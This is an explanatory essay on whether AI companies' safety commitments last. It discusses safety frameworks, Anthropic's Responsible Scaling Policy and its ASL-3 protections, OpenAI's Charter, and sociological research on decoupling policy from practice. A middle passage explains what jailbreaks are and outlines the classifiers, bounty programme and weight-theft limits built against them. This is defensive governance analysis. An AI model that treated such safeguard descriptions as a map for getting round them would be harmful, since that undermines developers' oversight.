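# How AI companies' governance commitments last and how they spread between companies

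## What a governance commitment is and what it means for one to last

A governance commitment is a company's public promise to take or avoid a stated action to keep its AI accountable or safe. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several smaller developers have promised to test new models for dangerous abilities, to hold back a model they cannot make safe, to publish risk assessments and to let outsiders check their work. Most of these promises are voluntary, so a company that finds one too burdensome can often rewrite it, or leave it in place and quietly stop following it.

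AI companies have backed their governance commitments in very different ways, from a single sentence about the good of humanity to a trust with a say in company decisions. Researchers disagree about which of these makes a commitment last. Because these companies compete for customers and staff, it also matters whether one company's promise leads the others to make it too.

### Four forms of commitment

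The loosest form of commitment is a stated mission, which declares a purpose or values but includes no procedure for carrying them out. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) opens with the company's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what people can do) "benefits all of humanity". That mission doesn't specify which tests OpenAI must run before a release or who must run them.

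A formal procedure is a written internal process with a trigger, a responsible person or body, and a required step or record. Anthropic has one for its Risk Report, a recurring public assessment of the overall risk from its models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets the trigger by date, requiring a report every three to six months. Staff experts draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and how it should affect the company's plans. They send their decision to the board, along with the internal criticism. Outsiders can check whether each report is published. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) came out in August and listed what had changed in the policy since the previous report.

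A legal structure, such as a corporate charter or a trust, gives some person or body rights over the company that its managers cannot simply set aside. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is separate from its management, approves the choice of outside reviewers for Risk Reports and can demand an outside review. If Anthropic defends a decision to go ahead largely by arguing that rivals' models pose the same dangers anyway, both the Trust and the board must approve the report. These powers are weaker than those a charter or trust agreement can grant, because they come from the policy, which the board can amend after consulting the Trust but without its consent.

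Companies also make pledges jointly, with one another or with a government. In September 2026 six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence" with President Trump. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) lists Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia as attending the White House meeting. *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) notes that the accord creates no legally binding rules, although the White House was considering whether to give it legal force.

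The forms overlap in practice. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies jointly pledged to publish safety frameworks, which consist mostly of formal procedure.

### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a company document that sets out how the company will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve safety frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Their names and details vary considerably, but most have the same basic components.

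A company begins with a threat, such as a terrorist using a model to help make a biological weapon, and asks how capable a model would have to be for the threat to become serious. That level of capability is called a capability threshold, and a model that reaches it requires stronger safeguards. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to give significant help with chemical or biological weapons to people with only a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. OpenAI uses two tiers. A model reaches "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, and "Critical" if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one.

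Staff or outside experts then test whether a model has crossed the threshold. They have to draw out everything the model can do, which developers call "elicitation", because careless testing can make a dangerous model look harmless. Results are often unclear. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), an August notice about a coming model named Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. It therefore matters a great deal whether a framework requires safeguards once a company has shown that a model is dangerous, or as soon as the company can no longer show that it is not.

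Crossing the threshold triggers a required safeguard. For the weapons threshold just described, Anthropic promises to keep or improve protections it calls ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). They include classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. Anthropic also pays outsiders who find ways around the protections, and it guards the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft.

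Many frameworks contain a pause clause, a promise to stop developing or deploying a model if its safeguards are not ready in time. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. Anthropic's original policy firmly committed it to pausing both, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. Since rewriting the policy in February 2026, Anthropic has promised to delay only in certain situations that depend on what its competitors are doing.

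Someone has to apply a company's commitments. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions to train or release models, checks major contracts against the Responsible Scaling Policy, settles disputes about what the policy means and receives reports from staff who think the company has breached it. If a report concerns the officer's own conduct, at least one board member must receive it. The officer has a great deal of discretion, and the post would achieve little if its holder did not want to use it.

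The last part is the amendment rule. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Trust. The company must publish the new version, with a record of the changes, by the day it takes effect. Anthropic had issued nine versions by July 2026. All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison provide for updates, but not all of them have a pause clause.

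These documents are mainly voluntary, but laws have begun to regulate them. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Companies have tended to respond to such laws in separate documents. In May, for example, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit Californian and European requirements, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

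### Four senses of lasting

Companies expect to change their frameworks when they write them, which makes it harder to tell whether a commitment has lasted. Suppose that in 2024 an AI company publishes a promise that before it releases a new model, its biosecurity team will test the model for at least four weeks and the head of the team will sign a report on the results.

Two years later the promise is still on the company's website, word for word, so in this first sense the commitment has lasted.

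In the second sense, a commitment lasts if the company still gives it people and money. The biosecurity team still has a head and a budget, though it has shrunk from twelve members to five while the company has doubled the number of models it releases. A generous observer would say the promise has lasted in this sense too.

In the third sense, a commitment lasts if the company does what the text says. The team tested the last three models for four weeks, then nine days, then two days, because the launch dates were fixed. Its head signed a report each time. The promise has plainly failed, but a visitor to the website could not tell, because the company never promised to publish how long the tests took.

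The fourth sense is whether the commitment achieves its intended effect, in this case that nobody builds a biological weapon with the model's help. This does not depend only on whether the team keeps its promise. The team might test every model for the full four weeks with questions that miss the dangerous abilities, and the model that got two days of testing may have been too weak to help anyone build a weapon. The public cares most about this fourth sense, but it is the hardest to observe. Catastrophes are rare, so a year without one is about as consistent with good luck as with good safeguards.

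Real organisations have also left pledges unfulfilled without withdrawing them. At the end of 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running index of published frameworks, still listed six organisations that had signed up to the Seoul commitments but published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

### Decoupling

Sociologists use the term "decoupling" for adopting a policy on paper while daily practice goes on as before. The idea comes from Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), which set out to explain why modern organisations kept adding formal rules, offices and programmes even though research kept finding that everyday work did not follow them.

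Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations adopt the structures that society regards as proper because doing so brings legitimacy and resources, whether or not the structures improve the work. But general rules fit particular tasks badly. An organisation that enforced all of them would get less done, and one that inspected its own compliance closely would create a public record of its failures. So organisations keep the rules, leave the work to the judgment of professionals and inspect it only lightly. They also tend to replace their real goals with ones they can more easily be seen to meet, so that hospitals, in Meyer and Rowan's example, "treat, not cure, patients".

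Decoupling does not require bad faith. In Meyer and Rowan's account, people inside a decoupled organisation mostly trust one another to do their jobs, and they work hard behind the scenes to keep things running. An AI company could therefore decouple its safety policy from its practice while most of its staff sincerely believed in the policy. Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling where outsiders find an organisation's output difficult to judge, and they named research and development units among their examples. The safety of a new AI model seems similarly difficult for outsiders to judge. But their article is theoretical. It proposes ideas for others to test, does not measure how common decoupling is, and cannot settle whether any given company has done it.

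### Why the text alone misleads

The obvious way to check whether a commitment has lasted is to compare the old document with the new one. This is useful, but it can miss that a commitment was dropped or wrongly suggest that one was.

A company can remove a passage from a published document while keeping, or even improving, the safeguard it describes. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding weaknesses in its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met the goal on 6 October and removed it from its list of goals on 19 October. Someone who compared only the old and new lists would see that the goal had been removed without learning that it had been met.

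The pause clause is a harder case. Nine months after Anthropic gave up its firm promise to pause, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Amodei attributed the decision to a wish for a higher standard of safety and not to any particular incident. This was roughly the kind of restraint the old clause was meant to secure, but the policy no longer required it. Anthropic (2026) had made clear in April, in the public log of its policy's versions, that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit. It was also free not to, so resuming training early would not breach the policy. One delay is also weak evidence of what the company would do with a rival close behind.

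Some commitments never enter the framework. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that Amodei also promised that day that after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research to improve future models. He made that promise in an essay, and it does not appear in the company's July policy.

A company can also fail to follow a commitment without changing its text. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the RSP and reported several lapses, though the relevant clauses had not changed. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and some of its tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step. These were small failures, and Anthropic judged the added risk minimal, but outsiders learned of them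 because the company chose to disclose them. Anthropic then extended the testing interval to six months, which brought the policy closer to what the company had been doing.

Vague wording makes this error easier to make. A clause that no conduct could breach may survive for decades, but its survival is worth very little. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that the framework's sections on safeguards set no level of assurance, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

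### Four views of what makes commitments last

One view is that formal procedures last best, because a named officer, a deadline and a required record keep working after people's attention moves elsewhere. A second is that commitments last through a stated mission and the people who hold it, because rules never cover every case and someone has to care about the purpose when they don't. A third is that only legal control is enough, because managers who can release themselves from a promise will eventually have a reason to. A fourth is that a commitment must be open to revision if it is to last at all. Anthropic (2026) took this view when it presented its rewritten policy as the product of two years' learning about the old policy's benefits and shortcomings.

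These four views can agree about a calm year at a well-run company. They differ on which promises companies have actually kept, rather than just left in print, and on what happens to a promise when the leader who made it leaves or the company changes owners. They also differ on pressure from rivals, investors and governments, which might hold a company to its word or give it an excuse to break it, and on how commitments spread. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top", the hope that one company's higher standard will push its rivals to match it. For that to work, rivals would have to copy either the wording of the standard or the officers, budgets and habits behind it, depending on which view is right.

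## The case for formal procedures

Supporters of formal procedures argue that managers seldom decide to break a promise. With launch dates to meet and customers to keep, managers repeatedly put assigned work ahead of a promise that no one is responsible for carrying out. A formal procedure makes keeping the promise part of someone's job.

Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses*, trace the idea to the sociologist Max Weber, who argued that executives with a specialised goal should appoint specialists to pursue it. They expect a gap between policy and practice (decoupling) where a goal is "everyone's responsibility but no one's primary responsibility", because busy managers go back to the targets they already had.

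### How a procedure works on the people inside a company

The company in the earlier example promises four weeks of biosecurity tests before each release. If nobody is responsible for keeping that promise, a product manager who wants to launch after two weeks can go ahead. If the head of biosecurity is responsible, the product manager has to ask her, and she has a reason to refuse because a missed test will count against her.

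It also helps if everyone in the company knows the rule and knows that everyone else knows it. Staff at an AI company disagree about how dangerous its models are, so an engineer who objects to a shortcut would have trouble winning an argument about the danger each time. The engineer can more easily point to a rule the chief executive has announced in public.

Most procedures allow exceptions, but anyone who wants one has to write a request, find someone to approve it and wait for the answer. Many small exceptions aren't worth the trouble. A written record of the reasons for a procedure also discourages changes years later. A manager who wants to cut the tests to two weeks in 2027 has to explain why the reasons written down in 2025 no longer hold, even if everyone who wrote them has left.

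This argument assumes only that people avoid embarrassment and extra work, not that a company's staff are unusually principled or that the company can't change its rules. That is probably why it appeals to people who distrust mission statements and doubt that strong laws will come soon.

### Anthropic's protections against jailbreaks

Holden Karnofsky has written the fullest inside account of such a procedure at an AI company. He worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of Responsible Scaling Policies. He began advising Anthropic on its policy about a year after the company adopted it, and joined full-time in January 2025, reporting to the Responsible Scaling Officer. He led the drafting of the rewritten policy and published his account on the day Anthropic released it, in February 2026.

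Karnofsky describes the policy's main purpose as a "forcing function", something that makes people act by a certain point. If a company has declared that a model with some dangerous ability is unsafe without a certain safeguard, it will try hard to have the safeguard ready before the model. He thinks this can work even when the company is free to change the declaration, because it would be embarrassing to fall short of a standard it has publicly tied to safety.

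His main example is resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving answers its developer has trained it to refuse. Under the policy, a model that reached the threshold for chemical and biological weapons needed the ASL-3 protections. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that a model also needed them if staff had not yet determined that it was far enough below the threshold.

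When Anthropic decided to prepare its AI Safety Level 3 protections, its latest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not require them, but the company expected that later models might (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). On 22 May 2025 Anthropic activated the protections for Claude Opus 4, although it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold. Nine months later, after a large randomised trial, Karnofsky reported that the company still had neither compelling evidence that the risk was high nor a good case that it was low.

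The classifiers were at the centre of the protections. Karnofsky says researchers prioritised them largely because of pressure from the policy, and the researchers had linked the work to the policy when they described it in January 2025. But a classifier that worked in the laboratory still needed the work of many other people before it could protect anyone. Engineers had to build it into the systems that serve Claude to users, make it run cheaply and smoothly, and update those systems as the classifier changed. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests it had blocked, and decided on requests for exemption. Others worked with the outside companies that offer Claude on their own platforms to make sure the same classifiers ran there.

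These jobs fell to many parts of the company with separate reporting lines and priorities. Many of the people involved were busy with other things and had their own opinions about what was dangerous. The Responsible Scaling Officer took part in the many decisions that might affect the goal and met regularly with staff across departments, while Karnofsky advised teams on what the commitments required of them. He thinks that without the policy, some teams would have cared about jailbreaks and others would not, and protection would have been weak because so many things had to go right at once.

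Anthropic also had to decide who could use its models without the classifiers, since some legitimate researchers need answers that the classifiers block. In its published safeguards report, Anthropic describes manually reviewing each such user to check whether the organisation is legitimate, whether it complies with Anthropic's policies and how well it protects information. The report also describes the contractors who watch forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen passwords, and the responses Anthropic has prepared if any are found.

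Anthropic wrote this report to show its board and the public why it believed it met the ASL-3 standard. Karnofsky, who worked on it, found that gathering information from so many places showed staff where their defences were weakest. Afterwards, when someone proposed a new exemption or a change to the classifiers, colleagues often remarked that they would have to explain it in the next update to the report. Nobody was forbidden to weaken the protections, but anyone who did would have to defend the change in writing. Anthropic later treated the report as a prototype for its Risk Reports.

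Karnofsky doubts that the threat of halting development contributed much to this. He thinks most of the policy's effect came from everyone at Anthropic knowing that its leaders had publicly backed the goal, so anyone who endangered it met resistance and might have to answer to someone senior. If he is right, a company could drop its pause clause, as he argued Anthropic should, and keep most of the benefit.

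He has a stake in this account. He helped to invent these policies, he works for the company he is describing, and his view of what gave them force supports the rewritten policy he was defending. No one can know what Anthropic would have done in 2025 without the policy. The company had other reasons to stop its model from helping to make weapons, including its reputation and possible lawsuits, and might have built something similar anyway. On the other hand, he volunteers, against his own interest, that he is "pretty uncertain" whether the jailbreak work deserved all the effort it received. Outsiders can also confirm the main events, since Anthropic released the model with its protections and published the report, but they have only his word for how much of this the policy caused.

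### Mixed results on security

The ASL-3 standard also required Anthropic to protect its model weights from theft, and Karnofsky calls the results mixed. The policy led the company to build security capacity faster, which he thinks was good. But much of the effort went into a few measures, above all a limit on how quickly data can leave the company's systems. A large model's weights take up so much storage that the limit slows down a thief copying them, which makes the thief easier to catch. Crouse (2025), in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, described the limit for general readers as a way to prevent anyone from stealing a complete set of weights.

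Karnofsky considers the limit a reasonable bet, but he worries that the focus on model weights left too little attention for the many small, dull improvements that would have protected the company against a wider range of attacks. A procedure directs effort towards whatever its text specifies, and its writers may have specified the wrong thing.

Staff also disagreed about what the security standard required, even though Anthropic had a named officer and a deadline. Some thought the company had to stop even a technically skilled employee with authorised access from stealing the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought the standard didn't cover such insiders, and he believes the company would probably have met this weaker requirement even without the limit on outgoing data.

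The next level, ASL-4, went worse. Staff generally understood it to require protection against state-backed thieves, and Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that their models would need it within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to meet that standard in time without stopping or drastically slowing the company's work. The urgency that had driven work on ASL-3 disappeared. Staff could try approaches that were unlikely to succeed, or improve security gradually and hope that their models would not trigger the requirement.

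He concluded that a target works best when it is ambitious but achievable. In the same way, he said, he would run a faster five-kilometre race trying to beat his own record than trying to beat the world record. Anthropic built its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of nonbinding safety goals, on this principle, and has promised to grade its own progress openly. But a company that sets and grades its own goals can choose ones it expects to reach.

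A harder problem with achievable targets is that they may not be enough to make a model safe. The old policy's requirements were based on what safety required, while the Roadmap's targets are based on what staff think they can do. A company can therefore meet every deadline it has set and still release something dangerous, so the case for formal procedures is strongest where the necessary safeguard is achievable, as it was for jailbreaks in 2025.

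### Evidence from 708 American workplaces

Kalev and her co-authors had hundreds of organisations to compare, whereas Anthropic is a single case. They wanted to know which corporate programmes had brought more white women, black women and black men into management. Large private employers in the United States must report the make-up of their workforce to the government every year. The researchers obtained these reports for 708 workplaces from 1971 to 2002, and asked a manager at each, usually in human resources, which of seven programmes the workplace had used and when.

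Three of the programmes gave a person or group responsibility for results. These were full-time diversity staff, committees drawn from several departments, and affirmative action plans, in which an employer sets yearly goals and assigns someone to pursue them. Two tried to change managers' behaviour, through training or by including diversity in their performance evaluations. The remaining two offered women and minority workers networks or mentors.

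The analysis compared each workplace before and after it adopted a programme, and adjusted for changes that affected all workplaces in a given year. This removes the effect of lasting differences between employers, such as one having always been friendlier to women. The results are changes in the odds that a manager belongs to a particular group. These odds are the share of managers in the group divided by the share outside it.

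| Programme | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative action plan | +9% | no clear change | +4% |
| Diversity committee | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Diversity training | no clear change | −7% | no clear change |
| Diversity evaluations of managers | +6% | no clear change | −8% |
| Networking programmes | +8% | no clear change | −9% |
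| Mentoring programmes | no clear change | +24% | no clear change |

Committees and full-time staff were the only programmes followed by gains for all three groups. Training had no measurable effect on two groups and was followed by a decline for the third. Yet by 2002, 39% of the workplaces offered training, while only 19% had a committee and 11% had full-time staff. Percentage increases make the gains look larger than they were, because some groups held very few management jobs to begin with. In the average workplace that set up a committee, black women's share of management jobs rose from 1.4% to 1.8%.

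Assigning responsibility also seemed to make other programmes work better. Training had better results for white women in workplaces that had a plan, a committee or diversity staff. Companies with federal contracts, which usually have to put a manager in charge of compliance, showed a similar pattern. White women and black men made gains after training at these companies, while white and black women saw losses after training at other companies. Federal inspections and discrimination lawsuits also preceded gains, so some of this evidence can also be used to argue for legal control.

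Giving someone the job of getting results helped in the workplaces studied, but adding paperwork in general did not. In one of the less prominent results, each additional formal personnel policy, such as written guidelines for hiring or promotion, was associated with about 1.5% lower odds for both black women and black men.

Employers did not adopt these programmes at random. A new chief executive might, for the same reason, both appoint a diversity manager and promote more women, which would make the appointment look more effective than it was. Kalev and colleagues looked for signs of such events in the years before adoption and reran the analysis using only workplaces that had adopted each programme, with much the same results. The government reports put all levels of management above first-line supervisors in one category, so the data cannot show whether anyone reached the top ranks.

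Their review of earlier research also complicates Karnofsky's advice about achievable targets. In a study of 3,091 federal contractors, the economist Jonathan Leonard found that hiring goals had positive effects even though they were wildly optimistic and almost no employer met them. However, missing a hiring goal has minor consequences for an employer, while missing a requirement under Anthropic's old policy could in principle have stopped the company's work. Perhaps unreachable targets do harm mainly when missing them has serious consequences.

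The biggest difficulty in applying all this to AI is measuring the outcome. A diversity officer and the government can both see each year whether the makeup of a company's management has changed. A Responsible Scaling Officer has no such number for catastrophic risk, and can more easily mistake a completed procedure for a safe model.

### Programmes that existed only on paper

Critics object that formal procedures easily become disconnected from what a company actually does and turn into box-ticking. Karnofsky himself warns that staff who find a safeguard unreasonable may try hard to satisfy its letter and ignore its spirit.

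In *The Symbolic Management of Stockholders*, the management researchers Westphal and Zajac (1998) used company records to measure how often this happens. In the 1980s, American investors were demanding that chief executives' pay depend more on results, and many companies announced long-term incentive plans, which reward executives if the company meets performance goals over several years. Among 408 large and medium-sized companies, the researchers found 197 new plans between 1985 and 1991. In 102 cases, slightly more than half, the company never made an award under the plan.

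Investors still rewarded the announcement. Over the two days around it, share prices rose about 2.1% more than expected at companies that never used their plans, and about 1.9% more at companies that did. These gains lasted at least a year. Among companies that never used their plans, the gain was 2.8% for those that said the plans would align executives' interests with shareholders'. Unused plans also seem to have reduced the pressure for other reforms. A company that had recently adopted a plan it never used had less than half the odds of taking the role of board chair away from its chief executive, compared with a company that had adopted no plan. Adopting a procedure and not using it can therefore be worse than having no procedure, if it leads outsiders to stop asking for one that is used.

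A second study, *Decoupling Policy from Practice* (Westphal and Zajac, 2001), examined share buyback plans at 412 companies. A typical plan stated how many shares the company could buy but not when it would buy them. In an average year with a plan in force, companies bought only about 9% of the shares available under it. They bought less when the chief executive had more power over the board, for example because he or she also chaired it or was already in office when most of the directors joined. They also bought less when their directors sat on the boards of other companies that had left such plans unfulfilled, which suggests that directors learned from one another how little would happen if a company didn't follow through.

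The individual effects were small. A company linked only to firms that had bought nothing would buy about two percentage points less in a year than one linked only to firms that had bought everything they announced. Some companies also had good reasons to hold back, such as an unexpected need for cash. But the plans had no deadlines, which made it easy for companies to do nothing, whether their reasons were good or bad.

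The two studies suggest that one safeguard against box-ticking in an AI company's procedures is a trigger that management cannot postpone indefinitely. Anthropic's ASL-3 rule had such a trigger, the release of a new model, and the company acted on it. Every company that ever made awards under its incentive plan started when it adopted the plan, so a procedure that goes unused the first time it should apply will probably stay unused.

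Whether a formal procedure works also depends on whom the responsible person answers to. Buyback plans restricted what chief executives could do with the company's money, and companies were least likely to carry them out where nobody could overrule the chief executive. A safety officer whose career depends on the executive who wants to launch is also in a weak position to overrule them. Access to the board helps only if the board is independent enough to act on the officer's concerns.

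Finally, a record should show what the company did as well as what it adopted, and somebody has to read it. The companies with unused incentive plans disclosed their awards, or the lack of them, in documents they sent to shareholders, and their share prices held up anyway. Karnofsky accepts that the text of Anthropic's new policy does not force the company to write good Risk Reports. He relies on outsiders to compare one company's reports with another's, and on employees who take the risks seriously enough to write good reports.

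## The case for a stated mission and the people who hold it

People who trust a stated mission more than a procedure start from Karnofsky's reliance on conscientious employees. Someone has to decide how hard to look for a model's dangers and how frankly to write about them, and no procedure can make that person care. On this view, a company keeps its promises as long as enough of its staff, including its leaders, believe in what the promises are for.

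### When the rules run out

Suppose the company that promised four weeks of biosecurity tests before each release builds a model and, instead of releasing it, uses it to design experiments in its own laboratories. The promise covers only releases, so the company doesn't have to test the model. An employee who knows only the rule won't ask for tests, but one who knows that the rule exists to keep people from building biological weapons will probably ask whether someone inside the company could misuse the model, and may insist on the tests anyway.

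*The Value of Corporate Culture* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2013) explains why a company might declare something a value instead of setting a target for it, using customer care as the example. An employee can save effort by skimping slightly on care. This is hard to prove and hurts the company's reputation only much later, so rules and bonuses do little to prevent it. If the company treats good care as a value, staff are not supposed to trade it against profit at all. People who already share the value are more likely to apply for jobs and to stay. Colleagues can also shun someone who treats customers badly, even if no court could establish exactly what that person did wrong.

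Safety testing is like customer care in that coworkers may notice lapses that managers miss. A tester who ignores an odd result on a Friday afternoon avoids a weekend's work, and managers will probably never find out, though a coworker at the next desk might.

Guiso and colleagues add that such a norm has to be coarse, because the people enforcing it need to recognise a violation. That is a good argument for keeping a mission short. Several thousand employees can't police the details of a long safety framework, but they can usually tell when a colleague is hiding a bad result. Most of the staff also have to share the norm, and the people at the top have to follow it visibly.

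### Selznick on organisations that stand for something

The sociologist Philip Selznick's *Leadership in Administration* (1957) is the classic account of how an organisation comes to hold values. *Leading Amidst Competing Technical and Institutional Demands* (Besharov and Khurana, 2012) sets out his argument and connects it to later research. Selznick first describes an organisation as a tool that its owners can redesign, or discard when they find a better one. Over time, people may come to value it "beyond the technical requirements of the task at hand". Members grow attached to its ways of doing things, and outsiders expect it to live up to them. Selznick called such an organisation an institution. Its members will resist a change that betrays what it stands for, even if the change would make it more efficient.

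He did not think such values were safe. In an earlier book he had studied the Tennessee Valley Authority, which Congress chartered in 1933 to develop a poor river basin in the American South. The Authority chose to run its farm programme through local agencies. This seemingly minor administrative choice won it powerful allies while it built up its main business, electric power. But it also led the Authority to defend a relatively prosperous group of farmers and to oppose conservation policies that it was supposed to promote.

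From cases like this Selznick concluded that leaders have to build a purpose into the organisation's structure as well as declare it. Early on, they should recruit a core of people who already hold its values and shield them from pressure to put efficiency first. Later they should add explicit goals, rules and lines of authority, so that the values depend less on those particular people. If this works, staff throughout the organisation protect its aims without being told to. Selznick also warned that leaders tend to avoid defining a purpose, partly because it is hard intellectual work and partly because a sharp definition upsets people who would lose by it. An organisation without a defined purpose drifts, "exposed to vagrant pressures".

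Selznick wanted rules, so supporters of formal procedures can also cite him, but he expected the rules to preserve a conviction that some people in the organisation already had. An AI company that followed his advice would hire people who cared about catastrophic risk before it wrote a safety framework, and would then put them in positions where pressure to meet launch dates could not easily affect them.

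Besharov and Khurana describe a more recent case in which such protection disappeared. Many American liberal arts colleges merged their admissions and financial aid offices and began to base aid decisions on enrolment and financial targets. The mergers took away much of the independence of aid officers, who had traditionally looked after the colleges' commitment to equal access. That commitment weakened without anyone having to rewrite a mission statement. An AI company could weaken its commitment to safety in a similar way by moving its safety testers into the product division.

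Selznick used case studies and argument to show how a purpose can take hold or decay, but he did not measure how often either happens.

### The mark left by a company's founding

A mission adopted at the start may be more likely to last than one added later. Stinchcombe's chapter *Social structure and organizations* (2000, first published in 1965) examines how the society around organisations shapes their internal life. *Social structure and the founding of organizations* (2010) summarises his argument that people can only set up the kinds of organisation that the laws, skills and customs of their time allow, and that the basic structure they choose then tends to stay much the same. For example, the building trade in cities still relies on specialised craftsmen, subcontractors and contracts with the customer, an arrangement that European cities developed before the industrial revolution.

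Stinchcombe argued that the old form persists because it still suits the work and because tradition and vested interests protect it. He was writing about whole types of organisation, so his argument doesn't show that any one company will keep its founders' promises. Later researchers extended the idea to individual organisations, which they describe as "imprinted" by their founding.

Some evidence at that level comes from a study of young technology companies in Silicon Valley. *Walking the Talk* (Burton and O'Reilly, 2004) recounts how Baron, Burton and Hannan classified the companies by their founders' beliefs about why people should work there, whom to hire and how to supervise them. These beliefs helped predict how the companies developed. For example, companies whose founders wanted a strong bond between staff and company later had fewer managers and administrators per employee. The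 beliefs also helped predict whether a company would replace its founder as chief executive. But these findings concern how companies manage their staff, which is quite different from a promise to the public.

Stinchcombe's reasons for persistence also suggest that founding promises are most at risk when nobody's job depends on them. An AI company that promises to build the best models soon employs many people whose jobs depend on keeping that promise. If it also promises to help a competitor in some circumstances, probably nobody's job will depend on that.

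### What the OpenAI Charter promised

OpenAI made both kinds of promise in its Charter, a statement of about 400 words published in 2018. The Charter defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI intended to build AGI itself but would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to build it. It worried that the last stage of development might become a race with no time for safety precautions, so it committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first.

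The Charter is fairly exact about what would trigger this promise, giving "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical condition. Someone would still have to estimate that chance and judge the rival's values and caution, and the people at OpenAI best placed to do so would also have the most to lose by concluding that the rival qualified. The promise applies only if the rival is likely to succeed first, so leaders who felt sure of their own lead would never have to act on it. It also excludes reckless rivals, so OpenAI would be free to race against the competitor it had most reason to fear.

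The Charter doesn't say who would decide. OpenAI would settle the details in "case-by-case agreements", so the rival would also have to consent. The Charter also gives no one a right to object. An employee who thought the moment had come could argue for it, but could not demand a formal decision or see the company's estimate of the odds.

OpenAI's second commitment was to avoid enabling uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". This one could come up every week, because almost any large contract with a government or corporation might trigger it. The Charter doesn't say how much concentration is too much or who should judge, so the first decision would presumably fall to whoever was negotiating the contract. Nobody has a stated right to challenge that decision. OpenAI also said that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", without naming anyone who could complain on humanity's behalf.

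A defender of the Charter would reply that these questions treat a mission as a procedure. In 2018 nobody could know which company would be ahead or what helping it would involve, and the wrong committee might have been set up to decide. The Charter gave every employee something to quote in an argument with a manager, and it gave the public a standard to hold the company to. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later cited the Charter's promise, along with a cap on shareholders' returns, as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome.

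Outsiders have used the Charter in this way. In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive published new principles that left out the Charter's promise to assist a rival. Euronews (2026) compared the two documents and reported what was missing. The omission was easy to spot because the promise had been written down eight years earlier. A news report can embarrass a company, but it cannot make it restore a promise.

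### Advertised values and the view from inside

If stated values guide what companies do, companies that advertise them should differ measurably from those that don't. To test this, Guiso and colleagues collected the values listed on the websites of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, between June and October 2011. Of these companies, 85% had a section on values. The researchers sorted the words into nine groups, and 70% of the companies listed a value from the group that included integrity, honesty and accountability.

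The researchers then compared these claims with four outcomes: Tobin's q (a company's market value relative to the value of its assets), return on sales, customer satisfaction and the frequency of class-action lawsuits. Companies that advertised integrity had more satisfied customers but did no better on the other three. In the version published in 2015, Guiso and colleagues concluded that "proclaimed values appear irrelevant".

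They got a different result when they asked employees. The Great Place to Work Institute surveys staff at companies that apply for its list of the best employers, and it gave the researchers access to its records for 2007 to 2011, which covered 679 businesses and 410,521 full-time employees. Employees rated statements from 1 (almost always untrue) to 5 (almost always true). The researchers used two of these statements to measure integrity, one that managers do what they say and one that they run the business honestly and ethically. In rating the first, employees came close to saying whether their company does what it has promised.

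Contented employees may rate their company highly on everything, including honesty. The researchers therefore adjusted for answers to a statement that should reflect general contentment but has little to do with integrity, either one about physical safety at work or one about feeling free to be oneself there. With the safety adjustment, a company that scored one standard deviation higher on matching actions to words had a Tobin's q 0.19 standard deviations higher. With the other adjustment, the difference was 0.47 standard deviations.

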